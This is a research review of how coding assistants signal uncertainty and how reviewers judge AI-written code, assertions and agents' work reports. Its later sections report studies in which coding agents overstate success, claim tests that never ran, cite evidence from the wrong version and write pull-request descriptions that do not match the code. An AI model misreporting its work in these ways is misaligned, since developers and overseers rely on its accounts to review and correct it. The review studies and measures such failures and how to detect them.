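A coding assistant can indicate uncertainty by marking the uncertain parts of its code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three flawed completions from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, with up to 10 minutes per completion.

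One version highlighted tokens (words or fragments of code) to which the model had given a low probability. This "generation probability" measures how predictable a token is, not whether it is correct. A new variable could have many reasonable names, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake.

The other version highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these, the researchers had other programmers fix the same completions and marked the tokens that at least four out of six had edited.

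| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 74% | 35% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlighting likely edits made programmers significantly faster than highlighting by generation probability, but its speed advantage over no highlights was only marginal. It also led them to add significantly less code than no highlights did. Generation-probability highlights had no significant benefit over no highlights on either measure. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

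The version with predicted edits had an unusual advantage, since its highlights came from people who had already solved the same three problems. Even so, it missed a defect in one task, where it marked a single stray "0". Deleting the "0" made the code pass every test participants could run, but the code still failed in a rare case the tests didn't cover. A programmer who relied on the highlight and the tests would have had no reason to keep looking.

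*HiLDe* (2025) highlights uncertain points in the code and offers alternatives for them. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) trains a completion tool to leave a blank for the programmer where it would otherwise guess. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to better estimate which parts of a program are wrong.

An assistant could also withhold code it is unsure about. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes HonestCoder, which generates 20 programs for each request and measures how similar they are. If they differ too much, it displays a message that it can't solve the problem. This method avoids relying on the probabilities the model assigns to its output, which are still a poor guide to whether code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026)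 found that average token confidence on two standard tests was typically above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs.

Agreement between a model's attempts can also mislead. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 real bugs. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 bugs, all five of its patches failed. These patches tended to resemble one another, which suggests that GPT-5 misread the problem the same way each time. A system that treats similar patches as a sign of confidence could pass these failed patches to the user.

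### How well coding models judge their own work

Researchers can also ask a model for the probability that its code is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. After an agent finished a patch, a second agent built on the same model read the patch and estimated its chance of success.

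The last column of the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen successful patch received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Telling success from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
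| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated how likely the patches were to work, and their estimates did little to distinguish working patches from failing ones. A reviewer could correct for a consistent overestimate by subtracting 40 points from every estimate, but adjusting them all by the same amount would not show which patches to check.

Seeing a plausible patch may contribute to agents' overconfidence. In one task, an agent that had read only the request and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. The reviewing agent, which had seen the patch, estimated 82%, and the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the patch was written separated successes from failures slightly better, though the differences were not significant.

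Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it added no information about which would fail. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance.

Models are better calibrated on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of calibration, reports an average gap of 7 points between stated confidence and accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, close to a human tester's 5. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 was 14 points, but 37 when it judged patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Good calibration in conversation is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on code.

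Other results on coding are more encouraging. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models try to fix real bugs, then asked how confident they were. The models scored between about 0.70 and 0.83 on the scale in the table's last column, though the average gap between confidence and success still ranged from 11 to 50 points. The scores might be better because the bugs came from an easier set, or because the models had just done the work themselves, while the reviewing agents in the other study could read the patches but not run them.

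Zhang and colleagues also reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual success by showing each model its own record on similar tasks. For example, a model that reports 90% confidence on tasks it has solved six times out of ten receives that record before giving its final estimate.

Newer models can err in either direction when rating their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own scores by an average of 20 points when rebuilding programs from scratch, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its own. A developer who has learned to discount one model's confidence may therefore have to readjust after an upgrade.

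These studies asked models for numerical confidence estimates, but developers mostly read summaries that nobody asked the model to calibrate. None of the studies measured whether phrases such as "completely fixed" appear more often with good patches than with bad ones. Some summaries also contain false claims, such as reports of tests that never ran, and better calibration alone wouldn't remove those.

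### When confident wording is useful

Confident wording is evidence that a change is correct only to the extent that an assistant uses it more often when it is right. Suppose that 20 out of 100 changes contain a defect, and that the assistant hedges as often as the models Sadi and colleagues studied, which hedged on 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. It would hedge on about 5 of the defective changes and 9 of the sound ones, so a hedged change would have a 36% chance of being defective. An unhedged change would have a 17% chance, only slightly below the 20% rate for all changes.

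In the earlier example of the discount fix, review was worth the time whenever the chance of a defect was above 10%. The hedge would be a good reason to look harder, but its absence wouldn't justify skipping review. For an unhedged change to have no more than a 10% chance of a defect, an assistant that left 90% of its correct changes unhedged could leave no more than 40% of its defective ones unhedged. The models in the factual study left 75% of their wrong answers unhedged.

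A team could measure how well its own assistant's confidence predicts reliable code by recording how sure each summary sounded and whether the change later needed repair. The record would have to cover similar tasks and one model version. It would also understate the risk of defects that take months to surface, so confident wording is most informative for work where mistakes show up quickly.

Wording is most likely to mislead when the assistant sounds equally sure about everything or has guessed at something the request left out. Both could be true of the discount fix. If so, the reviewer couldn't tell from "completely fixed" whether the code handles simultaneous requests, and a general "please review carefully" wouldn't help much either. "I haven't tested two requests arriving at the same instant" would be more useful because the reviewer would know what to check, even if the assistant is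 poorly calibrated.

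## Explanations, comments and polished code

Coding assistants usually explain the code they write, both in descriptions of the change and in comments (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores). These explanations can help a reviewer find a mistake, for example when the assistant notes that it hasn't tested simultaneous requests, but they can also make flawed code look finished.

### Right and wrong assertions

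In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot errors in assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that should hold and stops the program with an error if it doesn't. For example, the online shop could have an assertion that no order carries the same discount code twice. Some researchers want developers to review AI-written assertions or formal specifications instead of all the code, which works only if developers can tell which ones are correct.

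The experiment involved 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each received ten items showing a short function, a description of what it should do and an assertion about its result. Participants had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong for each of 26 functions.

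One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. This was its wrong assertion, in which `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the function's result:

`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

The assertion computes the expected result and compares it with what the function returned. It keeps each value from the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result, then sorts the values it kept. The "exactly once" condition does not remove repeats, although it looks as though it does. It counts values in the result, where each one appears only once anyway. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion computes [1, 1] and reports an error.

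Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the right one identified it correctly. On average, about 14 people judged each assertion, so figures for a single function are rough.

Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 74% of right assertions but only 49% of wrong ones, which is about chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion and was no lower when they were mistaken.

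Their approval was still slightly informative. Suppose that 20 out of 100 assertions are wrong. At these rates, programmers would approve 59 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 15% of the approved assertions would be wrong, compared with 20% before the review. They would also reject 21 correct assertions.

Kaufman and colleagues had not predicted the gap between right and wrong assertions, but it was statistically significant (p < .001). They suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or that finding a fault in a logical statement may be harder than confirming that it has none. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no assertions written by people.

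### What the comments changed

The researchers had set out to study comments. Each item came with either no comment or one of four kinds of comment describing the assertion. For the correct assertion about `common`, for example, the exact comment described the returned values as appearing in both lists, sorted and unique, while the under-specified comment left out uniqueness.

| Comment | How it described the assertion | Average response time |
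|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 94.3 s |
| Exact | Completely and correctly | 114.5 s |
| Over-specified | Added a condition that the assertion didn't contain | 109.6 s |
| Under-specified | Left out a condition | 111.8 s |
| Incorrect | Added one condition and left out another | 105.3 s |

Before collecting data, the team registered a prediction that comments would help. Even exact comments didn't help, whether the assertions were right or wrong. Participants spent 11 to 20 seconds longer on items with comments, so they probably read them, but the extra time did not make their judgments more accurate.

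Under-specified comments may have done harm. Participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = .037) and more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5, p = .005). They were also less accurate than with no comment (54% compared with 63%), but not significantly. The evidence for the difference in accuracy between under-specified and exact comments is modest because the researchers compared several kinds of comment and did not correct for the number of tests.

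Somewhat surprisingly, the paper reports no similar harm from over-specified comments, which described a stricter check than the assertion performed. One possible reason for the difference is that an incomplete comment contains nothing false for a reader to notice. A comment in the discount fix might read "Check whether the order already carries the code". That is true, and a reader could confirm it in seconds without thinking about two requests arriving at the same time.

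Other evidence also suggests that comments do little for understanding. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood AI-generated code in only 52 of 160 tasks, and their understanding was not clearly linked to whether the code had comments. Comments may matter more for acceptance. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment on comments and expertise as evidence that comments can make programmers more willing to adopt AI-generated code.

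### How programmers missed the errors

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. Each person saw three wrong assertions and two right ones, all with exact comments. Together they got 39 of the 50 judgments right. The researchers had picked functions with unusually large or small gaps between the two kinds of assertion, so this success rate isn't typical of the whole set.

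In 31 of the 50 cases, participants read the English description or comment first and then looked for confirmation in the code. They often went through the requirements one at a time, looking for the matching part of the assertion. This worked well when a part was missing, as when one participant noticed that an assertion never required the numbers to be integers.

The method works less well when every requirement has a matching part but one of those parts does the wrong thing. The wrong assertion for `common` has one part for shared values, one for sorting and one that seems to handle repeats, so someone ticking off requirements would find nothing missing.

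A counterexample such as [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes this sort of error immediately, but participants mostly tried counterexamples when they already suspected a problem. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier impression. Participants who thought an assertion was right only occasionally looked for a case that would break it.

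Participants relied at least partly on intuition for 12 judgments, which included 7 of the 11 mistakes in the sessions. One participant explained a judgment by saying, "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct".

These sessions help to interpret the response times in the main experiment. Participants who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Some of the extra time may have come after participants first doubted the assertion, while they worked through a counterexample to make sure. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that those who accepted a wrong assertion would have caught more errors by slowing down. They were also not much faster than participants who correctly approved a right assertion, who took 103 seconds.

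### Reasons for an AI reviewer's verdict

AI assistants also review code changes and can explain their verdicts briefly or at length. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 people online, about half of them working developers. Participants accepted or rejected nine real changes to a Python project after seeing GPT-4o's recommendation.

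For three of the changes, they saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons. For the rest, they saw all of this and detailed notes attached to particular pieces of code.

| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and notes on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

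People reported the most trust in the fullest explanations but agreed most often with the shorter ones. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant differences were that trust was higher with the full explanations than with none, and agreement was higher with the reasons alone than with none. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed notes gave participants more to disagree with. All the comments in which participants disagreed with or doubted the AI's reasoning came from the version with notes.

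The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had decided, so agreeing with it was always the right answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasons that look good would lead people to accept bad advice. A programming mistake also made some changes appear more often with one type of explanation than another, which could explain some of the differences.

Participants who had the reasons did not take significantly longer overall, even though the reasons averaged 320 words, which would take most people more than a minute to read. They must have skimmed the reasons or spent less time on the code.

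*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with AI decision aids, which found that explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, however, explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer easier to check. The comments in the assertion experiment restated the code in English, so the reader still had to work through the same logic. An example with two short lists would have been quicker to check.

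### ChatGPT's answers to programmers in 2023

Concern about well-written but wrong programming answers goes back to ChatGPT's first year. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, a Purdue University study by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so that figure is now only of historical interest.

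The part of the study that tested readers was much smaller. Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones in identical formatting. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time.

In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve attributed their mistakes to the logical, insightful explanations and the comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned a lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between participants' familiarity with a topic and the errors they missed.

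When participants explained which answers they preferred, four said they liked ChatGPT's well-structured and polite language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Kabir and colleagues conclude that polite language, a textbook style and thoroughness made participants less cautious.

That conclusion depends on people knowing why they were fooled. In the warm chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, few participants mentioned tone as an influence, so self-reports may miss some causes. They may also overstate others, since "It was well explained" is a natural thing to say after overlooking an error.

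The study also didn't vary style separately from the answers' other features. ChatGPT's answers were longer and more often wrong than the human ones. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and the researchers noticed phrases like "this will certainly fix it". Readers may have responded to the confidence as much as to the polish.

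Participants preferred the human answers to the polished AI answers 65% of the time and rated the human answers more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21. Every participant tested code from at least one answer. They tended to miss errors that were hard to check, such as those that required running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

### What practitioners say about polish

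Developers who write about code review today describe a similar problem. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and narrowed them to about 9,100 from 2025 and 2026 that dealt with code review. They had an AI model label passages by topic in a random sample of 3,100. They then used those labels to develop, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

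One factor is "surface plausibility", the clean and idiomatic look of AI-generated code. According to the theory, it reduces review depth, or how closely a person examines a change, and shallower review catches fewer problems. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another complained that senior developers were "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs".

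By contrast, a reviewer who distrusts AI code reads it more closely, catches more problems and takes longer. One developer said they treat it like the work of a junior colleague who is "super confident, but only moderately competent". According to the theory, polish weakens this distrust, while seeing an AI's output vary between runs strengthens it. Two reviewers could therefore react to the same tidy change in opposite ways, depending on what they had seen the assistant do before.

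All of this evidence comes from what practitioners say. The researchers did not watch anyone review code, and they describe the theory as proposed rather than validated. Some of the documents may be AI-generated, some come from companies that sell tools, and people who write about AI online are often early adopters with strong opinions. A developer who says others are rubber-stamping changes may also be guessing.

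Agarwal and colleagues also studied behaviour separately, using GitHub records. Among agents' pull requests that developers merged, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, which is roughly the rate for human-written ones. That share should have risen if polished code were persuading more people to skip review. But the records don't show how closely anyone read the code. The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time.

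### Less attention or harder-to-see errors

Practitioners complain about polished code for two reasons. Some say that reviewers look at it less carefully. Others say that a mistake is harder to see when everything around it looks right, which Agarwal and colleagues call camouflage.

The assertion experiment fits camouflage somewhat better. Participants knew that their only job was to judge whether each assertion was right, and they spent more than a minute and a half on a typical item, yet they still missed half of the wrong ones. Comments slowed them down without making them more accurate. However, time is a crude measure of attention, because someone can spend that long on an assertion without questioning it.

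None of these studies compared tidy and untidy versions of code with the same defect, so none measured the effect of polish. Programmers tend to rate readable code as more trustworthy, but a higher rating doesn't mean they will miss more errors in it. Readable code is also easier to understand, which should help a careful reviewer. A shorter review of a tidy change could mean the reviewer was careless or the code took less time to follow.

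AI-generated code may not be unusually polished. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found it broadly comparable to human-written code in readability. Practitioners who call it polished may be thinking of the explanations that come with it, or comparing it with the work of inexperienced colleagues, whose mistakes often come with other signs of trouble, such as untidy functions, that make a reviewer suspicious. An assistant can write tidy code without understanding the problem, so tidiness is a poor reason to review its code less carefully.

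Unfamiliarity could also explain some of the missed errors. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants write one program themselves and produce another with an AI chatbot, then look for errors that the researchers had planted in both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in their own code and finished 20% faster. This may be because they knew their own code better, regardless of how the generated code looked. But people reviewing a colleague's code are also unfamiliar with it, so unfamiliarity alone wouldn't make AI-generated code harder to review than a colleague's.

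An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by planting the same defect in a tidy and an untidy version of a change, then recording how long reviewers spent, where they looked and whether they found the defect.

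## Coding agents' accounts of their own changes

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes an account of what it did, as a closing message to the developer or as the description of a pull request. A reviewer can compare a code comment with the lines beside it, but an agent's account also covers things the finished code doesn't show, such as which tests the agent ran, what they found and where it sent the result. To check those claims, the reviewer needs the record of the session, which can be very long.

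### Why reviewers start from the summary

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and instead reviewed diffs, test results, plans and summaries of changes afterwards. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between".

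Reading an agent's code is slow because there is a lot of it and the developer didn't write it. When the agent corrects one thing, it may change others, so a careful reviewer has to read everything again. The agent's summary takes a minute to read and shows where to look first.

Starting with the summary is sensible if it is accurate, but an inaccurate summary may distort how the reviewer reads the code. A reviewer who reads the summary first and then looks for matching code, as programmers often did in the assertion experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, will check the changes it mentions and may not think about anything it leaves out.

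Habits varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code on serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. All the participants gave agents fairly small tasks, so they may have needed summaries less than developers whose agents work for hours.

### Comparing work reports with the record

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' accounts of their work with logs of the sessions. The study appeared in November 2026, but its data come from SWE-chat, a collection of public session logs that developers chose to share between January and April 2026. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and reported that Claude models produced about 95% of the replies whose model is known.

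Each log contains the developer's messages, the agent's replies, the commands the agent ran, and their output. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the log contradicts or doesn't support it. An unfaithful claim may therefore be true, and calling it unfaithful doesn't mean the agent intended to deceive.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers began with cases where a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the problem. They checked each disputed claim against the record of that work. They allowed for later changes, so a test of a repaired version didn't count as evidence about the original. They were able to classify 339 claims.

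| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for missing sound without ruling out the others. |
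| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. The researchers divide the categories into eleven subtypes, three of which make up overstated success. In 110 claims, the agent presented work as complete when part of it was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that the code didn't produce under some condition, and in 56 it treated a limited result as proof of something broader.

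The claim "The double discount is completely fixed" would belong with the unhandled conditions, because the fix fails when two requests arrive together. A limited result misled another developer, whose agent had tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should "start normally", but the plugin hung the next time the developer tried it. The agent could have reported the test accurately by adding that it hadn't tried the plugin in the real program.

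Agents often made unfaithful claims alongside real edits and passing tests, which makes the claims hard to catch with a quick check. A reviewer who confirmed that the 225 tests had passed would have found no reason to doubt "Done", even though the passing tests did not show that the work was done.

Every case began with a developer's objection, so these shares cover only the errors that developers noticed. Developers tend to notice when a feature is missing, but they may not question a wrong explanation of a bug. Resolving a disputed claim typically took three messages from the developer and about six minutes of recorded agent activity, though some cases took far longer.

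### How often reports are unfaithful

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each, whether or not anyone had complained. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more.

A smaller share of individual claims was unfaithful. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims used to test a detector were unfaithful, or roughly one in five. At least two-thirds of these came from the 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims each. A developer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

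The 37% figure covers only developers who work in public and agreed to share their logs. Sessions that developers abandoned may be missing. The researchers left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence, so the true share in this sample could be higher. The agents are at least seven months old, and newer ones may report their work more or less faithfully.

Tang and colleagues studied a larger collection that combines SWE-chat with other logs and covers 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and 22.6% of these episodes involved inaccurate reporting.

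That share rose over time, even as developers objected less often overall. The rise was not statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate reporting is more common in command-line sessions, which make up more of the later data, so the changing mix may explain part of the rise.

### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the preceding work. Its instructions draw on the four categories, so the model checks, for example, whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

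The published percentages imply these counts for the 2,356 claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

On the paper's overall measure, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful claims equally, FaithDetector scored 93% and the simple question scored 80%. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector detected that the user had to press a "Load more" button, while the simple question revealed no clear problem.

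Some of this advantage may come from the detector and the labels sharing a standard, because the same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and wrote the detector's instructions. A detector like this also needs the session record, but someone reviewing a colleague's pull request may have only the description and the code.

Automated checks that rely on the wording of a report can perform poorly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents on simulated tasks whose outcomes a program could verify. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on some kinds of customer-service task, compared with 3% on another. AI judges that read the transcripts scored at most 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and confident closing language swayed them. Advani didn't test whether it also sways people.

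### Descriptions that don't match the code

Some inaccuracies in pull request descriptions are detectable without the session record. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for such inaccuracies in 23,247 closed pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset from 2025 that several studies in this area use. It covers an early generation of five agents, which were released between November 2024 and May 2025 according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026).

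Gong and colleagues gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the code:

**score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file match + 0.3 × task match**

The length match compares the description's length with the amount of code changed. The file match checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task match compares the description's wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 of them, or 1.7%.

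They also classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description included a change the agent hadn't made. In 22%, it left out important changes, and in 19% it was incomplete or consisted of placeholder text.

| | Serious mismatch | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 406 | 22,841 |
| Accepted | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| Average time to merge, if accepted | 55.8 hours | 16.0 hours |
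| Average number of reviews | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The differences in acceptance and merge time remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed. This suggests that some reviewers notice mismatches. A reviewer who reads about new tests and finds none has good reason to reject the change or ask for an explanation, and waiting for an answer would delay the merge.

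However, Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. For the other four agents combined, the published figures imply acceptance rates of 62% with a serious mismatch and 82% without one.

Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer would close an empty pull request whatever its description contained, and would have little to say about it. That could also help explain why mismatched pull requests received slightly fewer reviews.

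### Why unnoticed mismatches are hard to count

The acceptance figures can't show how many mismatches get past reviewers, partly because the score misses many of them. When two researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches they found. The main analysis counts any mismatch the score missed as a matching description, and a reviewer may have missed it too.

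The score also doesn't measure what the code does. Suppose an agent falsely describes the discount fix as complete and mentions the new test for reloading the page. The description would probably still score well, because its length is about right, the test file exists and the wording suits a bug fix.

Overstated success of this kind was the most common problem in the work reports that Yang and colleagues studied. They found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, while Gong and colleagues found serious mismatches in 1.7% of pull requests. Much of the gap probably comes from Yang and colleagues' broader definition, but the two samples also cover different agents and users.

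The maintainers who accepted 115 of the mismatched pull requests may have missed the mismatches, or they may have noticed them and merged the changes because the code was fine. Distinguishing these cases would require an experiment with errors planted in the descriptions.

### Politeness, emojis and structure in pull requests

In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (February 2026), Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues measured the style of 33,596 pull request descriptions from AIDev, written by the same five agents. The paper is one of the few field studies of coding agents to measure anything close to warmth.

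The researchers counted emojis and 15 polite words and phrases, including "please", "happy to" and "let me know", per 1,000 characters of description. They also counted headings, lists and code blocks. To assess reviewers' reactions, they used a language model to classify 24,813 English comments as positive, neutral or negative.

The table combines their results with the number of pull requests per agent, which *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports for the same data. Dividing the first study's comment totals by the second's pull request totals gives the average number of comments per pull request.

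| Agent | Pull requests | Notable style | Comments per pull request | Merged | Median time until closed or merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | Many headings and lists | 0.2 | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Copilot | 4,970 | Long, with many code blocks | 3.3 | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | Standardised titles | 1.4 | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
| Cursor | 1,541 | Polite plain text | 0.8 | 65.2% | 0.9 hours |
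| Claude Code | 459 | Long, with many emojis | 2.0 | 59.0% | 2.0 hours |

Cursor's descriptions were notably polite, yet they drew the highest share of negative comments. Claude Code used the most emojis and drew the highest share of positive comments. The study can't isolate the effect of friendliness because it compares averages for five agents that differ in many other ways, rather than polite and less polite descriptions from the same agent.

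The politeness measure is also crude. One "please" in a 200-character description counts as much as five in a 1,000-character one, so a short, routine request can score as very polite. A negative comment doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer disliked the code. Watanabe and colleagues note that such comments often concern presentation, and Cursor's pull requests had the second-highest merge rate, after Codex's.

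The agents may also have received different work. Suppose a developer asks Codex to correct a sentence in the instructions for her own small project, while a company assigns Copilot a bug in a large program. The first change would probably go through faster and with fewer comments, even if both descriptions were written the same way. Codex made smaller changes than the other agents, and the study doesn't compare agents on the same type of task or within the same project.

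Codex's structured descriptions are linked to fast merges, but simpler tasks, better code or developers who work alone could equally explain the link. Headings and lists may still help reviewers understand a change quickly.

### What a one-minute merge can mean

Half of Codex's completed pull requests closed within 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute. That is too little time to review a substantial change properly, but the measurement starts when the pull request opens, and someone may have reviewed the change before then.

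Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitting account merged 77.5% of successful agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of successful human-written ones. When an agent works through a developer's account, the developer can read the diff and run the code before opening the pull request, then merge it in a few seconds. The record would look the same if the developer had merged the change without reading it.

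A long delay is not a reliable sign of careful review either. An agent may open a pull request when it starts work, so the delay can include its coding time. The pull request may also wait until a maintainer is free. Completion times are therefore a poor measure of review effort, whichever agent wrote the description.

### How much human review agents' changes receive

Comments and approvals are more direct evidence of review, though they are also incomplete. In the AIDev data, 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, which leaves 15.9% with visible human participation.

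That low figure seems to depend heavily on the project. In projects where the dataset included pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Many projects apparently leave little trace of human review, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

The content of people's comments differed more. In those projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Someone might write an instruction such as "fix the failing test" after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at a red warning. The remaining comments don't all show scrutiny either, because the researchers' category for human review includes messages such as "thanks" and "looks good to me".

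These figures may already be out of date. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues examined later GitHub records and found that merges of agents' work without human review had become much rarer by early 2026.

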